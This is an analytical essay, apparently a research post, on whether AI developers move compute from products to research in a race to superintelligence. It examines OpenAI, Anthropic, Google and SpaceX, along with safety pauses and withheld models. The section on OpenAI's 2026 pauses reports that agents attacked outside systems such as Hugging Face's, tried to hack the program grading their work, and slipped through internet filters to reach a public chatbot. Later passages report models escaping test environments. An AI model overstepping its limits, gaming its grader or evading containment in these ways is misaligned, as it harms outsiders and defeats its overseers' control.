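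The memo still leaves room for research. 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report on the memo, includes Brockman's statement that OpenAI should resist market pressures that get in the way of its mission. Brockman also said the company's most sustained investment would be in keeping its reasoning models at the frontier, because it expected them to be the main basis of its revenue for the next two years. A manager who expected superintelligence soon could also justify a great deal of research by its effect on time-discounted revenue, since discounting barely reduces a very large sum that is only a year or two away.

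OpenAI's finances limit diversion more than its ownership does. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, and in December it was struggling to raise $20 billion from investors. If it stopped selling altogether, it would lose about $50 billion a year in revenue. That would raise the 2027 figure to about $90 billion, and the $20 billion would cover less than three months of it. OpenAI would have to rely on its existing cash or on investors who were already hesitating, so it could afford a complete diversion much less easily than Anthropic could.

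OpenAI could more easily take compute from free users. It has 1.2 billion weekly users, and only about 100 million of them pay for a subscription. In 2025, free users accounted for nearly half of its spending on inference. If it limited their use, OpenAI would lose some advertising income and future subscribers but little immediate revenue. The number of users is also less important under Brockman's memo than it was, though OpenAI still plans to increase it.

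Investors might also support a larger diversion if they believed it would succeed. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualised revenue, so a quarter without sales would cost it about 1 percent of that valuation. A small improvement in its chance of reaching superintelligence first could be worth more than that. But AI companies' shares fell when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed its revenue target, which suggests that investors also treat current sales as evidence of a developer's future value.

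### Google and Meta

Google and Meta can fund AI research from advertising and other businesses, so either could give up its income from AI products for years without running short of money. But the parent companies decide how much compute Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get, and each lab competes for chips with the systems that select advertisements and posts. Taking chips from those systems would reduce the profits that fund the research, so executives would probably take them from less profitable uses first.

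Google also has to supply the capacity that Anthropic has contracted to buy, so it could not simply move those chips to DeepMind if it became alarmed about a rival. It may not want to either, because it has a financial stake in Anthropic. It bought shares in Anthropic's private sale in November, and it has agreed to cover some of the losses if the company that rents data centres on Anthropic's behalf stops paying. Google would share in the proceeds if Anthropic reached superintelligence first, so it has less reason than OpenAI does to sacrifice its own products to stop Anthropic from getting there.

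## When developers have moved compute between products and research

No developer is known to have moved compute because it believed a rival was months from superintelligence, but developers have moved chips and staff under ordinary commercial pressure. Those cases give some idea of how quickly they can do it, who decides, and which work loses compute when there isn't enough for everything. In the two clearest cases, research lost compute to products.

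### Research compute lent to popular launches

In March 2025 OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT, and far more people used it than the company had prepared for. OpenAI temporarily limited how many images people could make and took chips from research to keep the feature running. Greg Brockman later described this as a painful decision that gave up future progress to meet present demand. He attributed it to the number of users, not to anything a rival had done.

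In this case OpenAI moved compute from research to customers, which is the reverse of diversion. But it shows that OpenAI could move a useful number of chips at short notice, and that its leaders did so even though they thought research would suffer. Lending chips to a launch is an easier decision than diverting them from customers, because research gets its compute back once excitement over the new feature fades or new chips arrive. A developer that took chips from customers to win a race could not promise to return them by a certain date.

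When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Altman published the order in which OpenAI would prioritize its customers over the following months. Existing ChatGPT subscribers came first, then businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, up to the capacity it had already promised them. Free users came third and new business demand last. He also expected the company's computing capacity to roughly double within five months. The list left out research, so it doesn't show whether research lost any computing power. But it suggests that if OpenAI had to find chips for research, new business customers would go without service first, and then free users.

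Very few people would need to agree to such a move. Brockman said in October 2025 that Altman and Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's products, decided how much compute went to research and how much to products. The heads of research divided research's share among its projects.

benn argues that serving customers uses up the leader's chips, which would mean that every successful launch pulls compute away from research. On this account, OpenAI built GPT-5.5 during the six months before April 2026, while Anthropic was struggling to find enough chips to serve its customers. After the launch, OpenAI became the one with customers to serve. benn gives no compute figures, and OpenAI's behaviour only partly fits the theory, because midway through those six months it told its staff to drop other work and improve ChatGPT.

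### OpenAI's code red and the end of Sora

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and the model beat OpenAI's on many tests. At the start of December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, according to The Information and The Wall Street Journal. He wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and better adapted to each user. To do this, OpenAI delayed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman encouraged staff to change teams temporarily. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, about ten days later.

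The code red is the best-known example of a developer changing its priorities out of alarm at a rival's progress. But OpenAI was alarmed about losing users, and it responded by trying to keep them. The memo mainly reassigned staff, moving them from new products to ChatGPT. It can't have added much to the training of GPT-5.2, which must have been nearly finished by then. Users may have waited longer for some features, but the code red was meant to benefit ChatGPT's users.

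OpenAI came closer to diversion when it closed Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, which take a lot of compute to generate. When it announced the closure in March 2026, OpenAI mentioned growing demand for compute and said Sora's researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. Earlier that month, according to The Wall Street Journal, Simo had told staff to stop being distracted by side projects and had called Anthropic's success with business customers a wake-up call.

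OpenAI's leaders had a rival in mind when they ended Sora's service, but whether research gained the chips is less clear. OpenAI did not publish how many chips Sora had used or where they went next. Sacra's *Service reliability over model hype* links OpenAI's decision to cut side products with its push into coding and business software. By that account, OpenAI wanted enough capacity to keep its next model available after launch, because customers switch to a competitor when a popular model becomes slow or hits its limits. If so, the chips went from serving one group of customers to serving another.

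OpenAI might have closed Sora whatever Anthropic did. The video app had high running costs and brought in little revenue, which made it an obvious product to close as the company prepared to sell shares. OpenAI may have moved some of Sora's chips to training. If so, the closure would meet the first two tests. It would also meet the third, but only in the weak sense that OpenAI was trying to win back customers.

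### Anthropic's usage limits

Anthropic, the rival OpenAI was worried about, had more customers in early 2026 than its chips could serve. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Anthropic's main services were working only about 99.1 percent of the time, which amounts to nearly 80 hours of downtime a year.

Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use within any five hours, and then made use at the busiest times count for more of that allowance. The busy period ran from 1pm to 7pm GMT, when people in both Europe and America are at work (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). This kind of limit is a sign of a shortage of chips rather than their diversion to research, because it encourages customers to move their work to quieter hours, when Anthropic has chips to spare. A developer that wanted to free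 chips for research all day would have more reason to cut the total amount customers could use.

When Anthropic found more compute, the first use it announced was easing the limits on customers. On 6 May it announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the company announced at the same time that it would lift the five-hour caps for most paying subscribers.

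Anthropic may still have favoured research. It manages its compute as one pool, so SpaceX's chips could serve customers while other chips went to research. Its accounts suggest that serving paying customers made up at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, when it was rationing their use. Anthropic could have temporarily moved research chips to its products until the queues disappeared, as OpenAI did in March 2025. Any chips it did move were too few to end the rationing.

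The rationing still fails the third test on the available evidence. Anthropic blamed demand, which had certainly grown, and named no rival. It is also hard to say whether customers got less than Anthropic had planned to give them, because demand had probably outgrown any plan. But keeping chips in research while customers wait suggests that Anthropic would annoy its customers a good deal to protect its research, so it might find moving computing power from products to training easier than OpenAI would.

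### How Google divides its chips

Google has to divide its chips among Google Cloud customers, its own products, and DeepMind's research, and its leaders have said publicly that it doesn't have enough. According to CNBC, chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff in November 2025 that the video model Veo would have attracted more users if Google had had the compute to offer it to more people in the Gemini app. At the same meeting, Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said the company needed to double its capacity for serving AI models every six months.

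Both men described a shortage of compute for products. The shortage could have arisen because DeepMind was protecting its research, or simply because demand had outgrown supply. Google has not said whether the split of compute between DeepMind's research and Google's products changed when OpenAI or Anthropic pulled ahead.

Google has also looked for chips elsewhere. It pays SpaceX, a competitor, about $800 million a month for compute, according to Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, while selling capacity of its own to Anthropic, another competitor. Google presumably prefers renting more chips to breaking a contract or taking chips from its own teams. As long as it can find chips to rent, it can put off choosing between its products and its research.

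### SpaceX rents its chips to rivals

SpaceX supplied the extra chips to both Anthropic and Google. It had merged with xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, in February 2026, and within months it was renting much of its compute to companies with competing models. This is the largest movement of compute among the documented cases, and it was the opposite of a shift from products to training.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported from SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic's original agreement with SpaceX was worth nearly $45 billion over three years. The two companies enlarged the agreement over the following months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms SpaceX gave investors in June with those in Anthropic's prospectus in October.

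| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Possible total | about $44 to $46 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| Either side can first give notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |
| Earliest end | early November 2026 | early April and end of May 2027 |

The October column has two dates because Anthropic described two agreements. Anthropic expected to receive the last of the capacity in December. In the third quarter, before full delivery, it apparently paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion. That is about two thirds of the revenue of SpaceX's AI division, which also includes Grok and the coding tool Cursor.

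#### The reasons SpaceX gave

SpaceX gave different explanations to different audiences. In its prospectus, the company said it had "sufficient capacity" to train and run its own models while meeting its obligations to customers, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. It was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, according to the passage Willison quotes, and renting out what it called "select compute capacity".

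In June, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) gave a less flattering explanation, reporting that SpaceX had struggled to use that data centre for Grok. SpaceX had tried to connect the site to two others more than ten miles away, but the signals between them took too long. The site also had an ageing network and several generations of Nvidia chips, whereas the newer sites use one generation throughout. On this account, SpaceX rented out chips that were worth less to its own researchers than to a tenant. Mixed chips in one place can still serve customers well, and Anthropic needed computing power mostly for that.

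The approaching share sale was a third possible motive, because a contract for $15 billion a year made SpaceX look better to investors. Alderson suspects that the share sale, the shortage of compute and SpaceX's skill at building data centres all played a part.

In August, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, renamed an internal engineering chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". In November, The New York Times reported that he had told employees the company was falling behind in AI, so renting out its compute paid better than using it for its own AI products. *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes his message to them: "The only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks". GPUs are chips that train and run AI models. Musk added that a company that could not pay for its chips would go bankrupt or become a computer rental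 company. This sounds more like a warning to make Grok earn money than a plan to abandon it.

He also asked engineers to justify their use of expensive chips, because SpaceX could rent them out instead. At the June rate, Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or about $3,800 per chip. Using 1,000 chips for a month-long experiment would therefore cost SpaceX about $3.8 million in lost rent. Many experiments that seemed worth running on spare chips would no longer seem worth running at that price.

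Other SpaceX projects lost staff. The company closed its AI companions project in September and moved engineers from Digital Optimus, an AI worker, to Grok's core abilities. In November it laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Faisal's *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (2026) adds that a skeleton crew stayed to maintain the product. Users could therefore keep making images for the time being. Nobody has reported whether the team's research chips went to Grok's core model or to a tenant.

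#### Giving up ground or paying for another attempt

The name of Musk's engineering chat describes the discouragement effect on trailing competitors almost exactly, but SpaceX has kept investing. Its AI division spent $16.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX may be renting out chips now to pay for a stronger attempt later.

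Musk wrote in June that SpaceX had asked for the short contract because "we might need the compute back at some point", as Malik (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. The same week, SpaceX's lawyers told the US securities regulator that the company could use the chips for its own models if Anthropic left. They had a reason to say this, because they were arguing that SpaceX did not depend on Anthropic and so did not have to publish the contracts.

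SpaceX also seems to have kept a good part of its compute. Huxiu's *SpaceX三季度营收145.8亿美元超预期，AI算力租赁收入占比首次过半* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's results, puts the rent from five tenants at $54.5 billion a year. Its estimate of what 10 gigawatts of new capacity would earn at current prices implies roughly $40 to $50 billion a year per gigawatt. At those prices, the five tenants would be using 1.1 to 1.3 gigawatts, between about a third and a half of the 2.5 to 3 gigawatts SpaceX aimed to have running by the end of 2026. The rest would be available for Grok and Cursor if SpaceX finished its new sites on time.

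The rent helps pay for SpaceX's expansion but doesn't come close to covering it. At full rates, Anthropic and Google together would pay $11.7 billion a quarter, while SpaceX planned to spend $35 to $40 billion on equipment and buildings in the fourth quarter. Huxiu expects the company to start raising more money in the first half of 2027. Large, reliable tenants would make that easier, which is another way renting out compute now could pay for training later.

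The later terms fit less well with a plan to take the chips back soon. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have recovered them by early November. By October it had agreed to wait until April and May 2027, and to supply much more in the meantime. According to Faisal, Musk said in November that Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts, which is as much as SpaceX plans to add in all of 2027. If Anthropic took all of it, none of the new capacity would go to Grok.

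Even after April, the 90-day notice period would make the chips hard for SpaceX to use in a race. In Gan's research model, the second half of the rise to superintelligence takes about three months. If SpaceX waited until a rival was halfway there to give notice, it would get its chips back about when the rival finished. To get any benefit, SpaceX would have to give notice much earlier, on weaker evidence, and Anthropic would learn from the notice that something had alarmed SpaceX.

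Unlike ordinary diversion, taking back the chips would also hurt the rival that was using them. Suppose a third of Anthropic's compute came from SpaceX. If Anthropic lost that third and cut its research compute in proportion, its research would slow by about 18 percent, based on Gan's research elasticity of 0.5, while SpaceX's would speed up. Anthropic could instead give its customers less compute, so SpaceX's decision might force Anthropic to divert compute too.

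This would cost SpaceX a large share of its revenue just as its spending on new data centres was peaking. Anthropic's full payments would make up about half of the total if SpaceX's other revenue stayed at the third-quarter level. SpaceX has probably accepted a weaker position for now but kept the ability to compete again later. How it uses the chips that arrive in 2027 will be better evidence of its intentions than anything it has told investors or staff.

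### The cases compared

| Case | What moved, and where | Stated reason | Was a rival's progress mentioned? | Result on the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's image generator, March 2025 | Chips, from research to a product | More users than expected | No | Fails: research lost compute |
| OpenAI's code red, December 2025 | Mainly staff, from new products to ChatGPT | Improving ChatGPT | Yes, Google's | Fails: the aim was to give users more |
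| OpenAI's closure of Sora, March 2026 | Chips, from a video app to uses OpenAI did not specify | Focus and demand for compute | Yes, Anthropic's | Unclear: research may not have gained |
| Anthropic's usage limits, early 2026 | No known transfer; customers had to ration their use | Demand above capacity | No | Unclear on customers; no evidence of the cause |
| Google's division of chips, since 2025 | No known transfer | Shortage for products | No | Too little information |
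| SpaceX's rentals, from May 2026 | Chips, from SpaceX to rival developers | Spare capacity, then higher revenue | Yes, rivals' in general | Fails: SpaceX's own research had fewer chips to use |
| SpaceX's cuts to Grok Imagine, November 2026 | Staff left; the use of the chips is unknown | Revenue from each chip | Yes, rivals' in general | Unclear: research may not have gained |

None of the seven cases clearly meets all three tests. When a rival's progress did prompt a change, the developer was trying to keep its customers or earn more from its chips. That makes sense while developers are competing mainly for customers. If managers came to think the first company to reach superintelligence would win something far more valuable than this year's customers, the same competitive instinct could lead them to move chips from products to training.

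### Why outsiders would miss some diversions

The public record probably overrepresents transfers from research to products. An executive can be proud to talk about moving compute to the image generator, because it shows that people loved the product and that the company put them first. Executives have less reason to disclose a transfer from products to research, because customers would want to know why they were waiting and rivals would learn what the company was working on.

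Leaks only partly make up for this. The accounts of the code red and of Musk's messages came from employees, and people who have just lost their jobs or projects have more reason to talk to a journalist than researchers who have quietly received more chips. Reporters also find it easier to confirm that a team has gone than to find out how its chips were used afterward. With both Sora and Grok Imagine, the closure or layoffs became public, but the new use of the chips did not.

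The companies' stated reasons also deserve some suspicion. SpaceX told investors that it had enough compute for everyone, and three months later Musk was telling engineers that they could not compete. Both statements might have been true at the time, but anyone who had read only the prospectus would have attributed the rentals to spare capacity. Anthropic and OpenAI both blame demand when customers can't get what they want. Demand was rising fast, but a company that had given the chips to research would naturally blame demand too.

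If a developer diverted compute only by letting its products grow more slowly than planned, journalists would have no closure or layoffs to report. Developers have been adding compute so quickly that they have had many chances to do this, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it has never happened.

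## When developers have delayed or withheld models

Outsiders can usually see that a launch is late, even when they can't see how a developer uses its chips. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed models or paused training, and both gave safety as the reason. A developer in a race might also withhold its best model for its own use, so the stated reason has to be checked against how the company used the model internally.

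### Four reasons to hold back a model

A developer may delay or withhold a model because it thinks the model is unsafe, wants to use it to get ahead, lacks the chips to serve it, or fears that rivals will copy it. Each reason would lead to different behaviour.

| Reason | The developer's own use and training | Access for outsiders | Likely time of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Limited too | None, or trusted users only | When safeguards improve |
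| Racing | Continues or grows | None | When secrecy no longer helps |
| Scarce compute | Continues | Rationed | When more chips arrive |
| Fear of copying | Continues | Restricted, especially access to the model's full answers | When copying is harder or matters less |

What a developer lets its own researchers do with a model it has held back should therefore help to show whether its motive is safety or racing, but this depends on which danger it fears. A developer worried only about misuse, such as a customer using the model to break into computers, would keep the model from the public and go on using it for research, exactly as a racing developer would. A developer worried about safety has reason to limit its own use and training only if it fears that the model itself will act against instructions or that someone will steal it.

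### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations. It wanted them to use the model to repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said it was limiting access because it was worried about misuse, and its choice of users is consistent with that.

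Other reasons could have contributed to Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview to a handful of known partners. The restriction made the model harder to copy through its answers, because copying takes billions of tokens, which the partners could hardly collect unnoticed. Anthropic was also short of chips that spring. But when it rented SpaceX's data centre in May, it announced looser limits for existing subscribers rather than general access to Mythos Preview, which is slight evidence that chips were not the main obstacle.

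Racing is harder to rule out as a motive, because Anthropic's own staff could still use the model under the restriction. But a company trying to hide its best model from rivals would probably not have announced the model's abilities and let other companies try it.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's first pause came after a swarm of its AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents tried to hack the program that graded their work. Separately, OpenAI found signs that an unreleased model called Astra could be a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's policy committed it to pausing development at that level.

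OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In August it said, "Our largest planned frontier RL run remains on hold", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Smaller training runs continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many research jobs involving Astra also stayed paused until they could meet stricter security rules. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the measures had delayed frontier research at great cost.

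Customers kept their service throughout the August pause. A developer racing in secret would instead keep research going and let customers wait, so the pause is good evidence that safety can outweigh speed.

OpenAI did not keep GPT-6 Astra to itself for long either. It had launched the model by 11 September, when Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had left the company short of compute. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so that it could serve the existing ones. If scarce compute had been the reason for the delay, OpenAI would presumably have waited for more chips instead of launching the model and then limiting access.

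Nobody has reported what happened to the chips that the paused training would have used. They might have gone to smaller experiments or to customers, or stood idle. If the largest run was still on hold in September, OpenAI was turning away new subscribers while it had chips set aside for training it could not yet do. That would suggest the chips were hard to reassign or OpenAI wanted them ready for research.

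The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that an automatic monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with access to tools. It decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one. ChatGPT and the service for outside software developers carried on as normal. The pause ended on 1 October.

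During this pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorised behaviour. The company restricted training, internal use and release within the same fortnight, as one would expect if it was worried about the model itself.

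OpenAI also had selfish reasons to slow down. An agent that attacks outsiders can lead to lawsuits. Employees had resigned, former researchers had issued public warnings, and the company announced the GPT-6.1 delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Such pressure can lead a company to pause even if its managers are not very worried. But OpenAI still gave up research time while its rivals could carry on.

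#### How much time a pause costs

The time lost depends heavily on when the pause comes. In Gan's research model, a complete two-week halt at the start of the takeoff period would delay superintelligence by only about five days, because the developer makes up the lost research later with a much larger fleet. The same halt just before the finish would delay it by almost the full two weeks. OpenAI's pauses were partial, so if they came early in the takeoff period, the delay was even shorter. A company that accepts a pause now might refuse one when a rival is about to finish.

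OpenAI's leaders seemed aware of the drawbacks of slowing down alone. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said AI companies might have to slow down as automated research advances and monitoring becomes less reliable. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause that rivals would join.

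Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, partly because, it argued, a developer pausing alone might be overtaken by less careful ones. In this case, competition affected a safety policy, six months before OpenAI's first pause.

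### Anthropic's decisions in November

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced three measures, which have very different effects on a race. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and promised a short wait before using new models for some kinds of research.

#### The pretraining delay

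Anthropic delayed a model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect its weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them can run it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision and that six weeks is very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

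Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate a much smaller effect. In their model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although they suspect this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the six-week delay, and the training run can use what the researchers learn.

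Both claims can be true. Customers may well get the next model six weeks later, and a competitor could win some of them in that time, even though the research that leads to superintelligence hardly slows down. For comparison, if Anthropic stopped all its capability research for six weeks at the start of Gan's takeoff period, superintelligence would arrive about 15 days later.

Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would use the six-week pause to train them further, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. As with diversion, whether this is a real delay depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. Amodei says that it had planned to start in November, so the delay is real if that plan was firm.

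Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training after finding that its own models had escaped from test environments, according to the same Chinese report. This took staff away from products without speeding up capabilities research.

#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's third measure, the most directly opposed to racing, is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei presented this as an experiment and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days.

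During the wait, a racing developer can't use the new model for the purpose it would value most. This slows the developer less than it might seem to, because researchers can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland and his colleagues estimated the effect of keeping up such waits throughout the takeoff period. Gould and Bostock (2026) made their own estimates in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, but they used the same group's latest takeoff model, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

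| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 5 months | not given |

Lifland gives a single range for waits of 60 to 90 days. The table uses the low end of that range for the 60-day wait, which is an assumption. The total delay can be longer than the wait because slower research also delays every later model.

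These figures also give a rough idea of how much new models help research. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would lose a developer about 4.1 months. That is slightly more than the 3.4 months a developer saves in Gan's model by moving all its customers' compute to research. The two analyses differ too much for an exact comparison, but using the best model promptly may matter about as much in a race as all the chips that serve customers.

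Critics thought Anthropic had offered far too little. The statistician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a precipice. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thought that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. Lifland was less critical, calling the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and good preparation for longer waits.

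The promise will also be hard to check from outside. It doesn't cover safety research, which can be hard to distinguish from capability research. A company that improves its models continuously has some freedom to decide when training ends and the 14 days begin. Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and they might notice if researchers began using a new model early.

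### How an unreleased model could help in a race

The usual argument for withholding a model in a race starts from the use of AI agents in research. If a new model makes a developer's researchers much faster, the developer has a strong reason to use it internally at once. Research agents already account for a fast-growing share of OpenAI's research compute. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build its successors.

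A developer's own staff can run experiments with a model whether or not customers can use it too. A racing developer would therefore need another reason to withhold the model, either to save the chips that a launch would use or to avoid helping rivals.

The chips freed by withholding a model could be very useful for research. GPT-6 Astra was so popular that OpenAI had to turn new customers away. If cancelling launches like this one let a developer raise research from 50 to 60 percent of its compute throughout Gan's takeoff period, it would finish about a month sooner. But the developer might get much of that benefit, and still earn some revenue, by releasing the model at a high price or with tight limits.

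Releasing a model helps rivals, who can train on its answers and use it in their own research. The leading American developers now have models of similar ability, so a rival gains little from access to a slightly better one. Withholding would matter more if one developer pulled well ahead, because rivals could then learn things from its model's answers that they could not work out themselves. Secrecy would also hide the lead, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, uncertainty about what a company is hiding can itself start a race.

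Ordinary safety procedures already let staff use a model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for models in research, in use by staff and on general release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. If safety rules delay release more than internal use, this head start grows, whether or not the company intends it.

Anthropic's November measures could give it an advantage that a racing developer would want, even if its concern about misuse is sincere. Its researchers can use a new frontier model for capability research after 14 days, while the public must wait until the misuse filters are good enough, which could take months. The delay in public release therefore gives outsiders only weak evidence about Anthropic's motive. The 14-day wait is better evidence because it delays the company's own research and does nothing to prevent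 misuse by customers.

#### Models that never come out

Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that some employees at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Many no longer believed that their companies' strongest existing models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests.

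OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Its point about safety is strong, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and a policy of keeping models internal would not have stopped them.

If a company kept a model internal because it was hard to control, but let thousands of copies of it do AI research, it would be taking much of the risk it claimed to be avoiding, which would be strong evidence of racing. Restricting the model's research use as well would be consistent with the company's stated safety concerns. The debate that Axios describes is among staff, and neither company has announced that it will keep all its future frontier models internal.

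Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence even as it slows down. Amodei argues that a company at the front can move other companies towards safer practices, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay there. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. On either account, Anthropic would find it hard to accept a pause long enough to lose its place at the front.

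Afterimage, a commenter on the pretraining delay, did not expect Amodei to announce a fake pause now, because Anthropic would lose trust for a very small gain, but thought he might do so if superintelligence were less than a few months away. Gan's model supports the part about gains, since time lost near the finish matters far more in it than time lost at the start. The pauses of 2026 are evidence of how developers behave when they think they can catch up afterwards.

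### What a developer gives up by withholding

The most obvious loss from withholding a model is revenue. The developer may never recover it, because a model can go out of date within months, as GPT-5 arguably did. By then customers might no longer want the model, and the developer would have paid for the training and earned nothing from sales, though its researchers could have used the model in the meantime.

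Customers also show a developer where its model fails. They try tasks that no internal tester has thought of, and the developer can use some of what it learns to train the next model. Research agents produce plenty of data about coding and experiments, but that data is a poor substitute for questions from millions of people about law, medicine or their own businesses. Losing this feedback from customers would probably matter to a developer that wanted AI to surpass experts in every field, though it might not matter much to one interested only in automating AI research.

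Investors have fewer ways to judge a company that keeps its best work secret. They might accept private demonstrations, but these could leak, and a listed company can't easily tell some shareholders what it hides from others. A successful launch gives everyone the same evidence and helps pay for the next set of chips.

The effect on recruiting is less clear. Researchers like to work on models that people use, and a secret project offers them less public credit. But Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. If he is right, a developer that delays a model for safety may attract staff who partly make up for the lost sales. A developer that hides a model to win a race would find it much harder to attract people that way.

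Amodei also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, but says it doesn't always do so.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence set out to do without all these benefits. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. It has no customers to serve, so it can use all its compute for research from the start.

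Investors were willing to fund this approach. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, when it was reportedly valued at $32 billion. Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the company was less far behind in research than its funding suggested, because larger developers use so much of their compute to serve customers and build products. His argument has some merit, but OpenAI, helped by revenue from its customers, spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025 alone, well over twice what Safe Superintelligence had raised in total.

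By then, Sutskever was more open to releasing something before reaching superintelligence. He told Patel that the default plan was still to go straight to superintelligence, because this spared the company from day-to-day market competition. But he might change the plan if superintelligence took a long time to build, and he had come to see value in letting the world experience powerful AI sooner. He also expected any release to be gradual.

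## What studies of earlier technology races found

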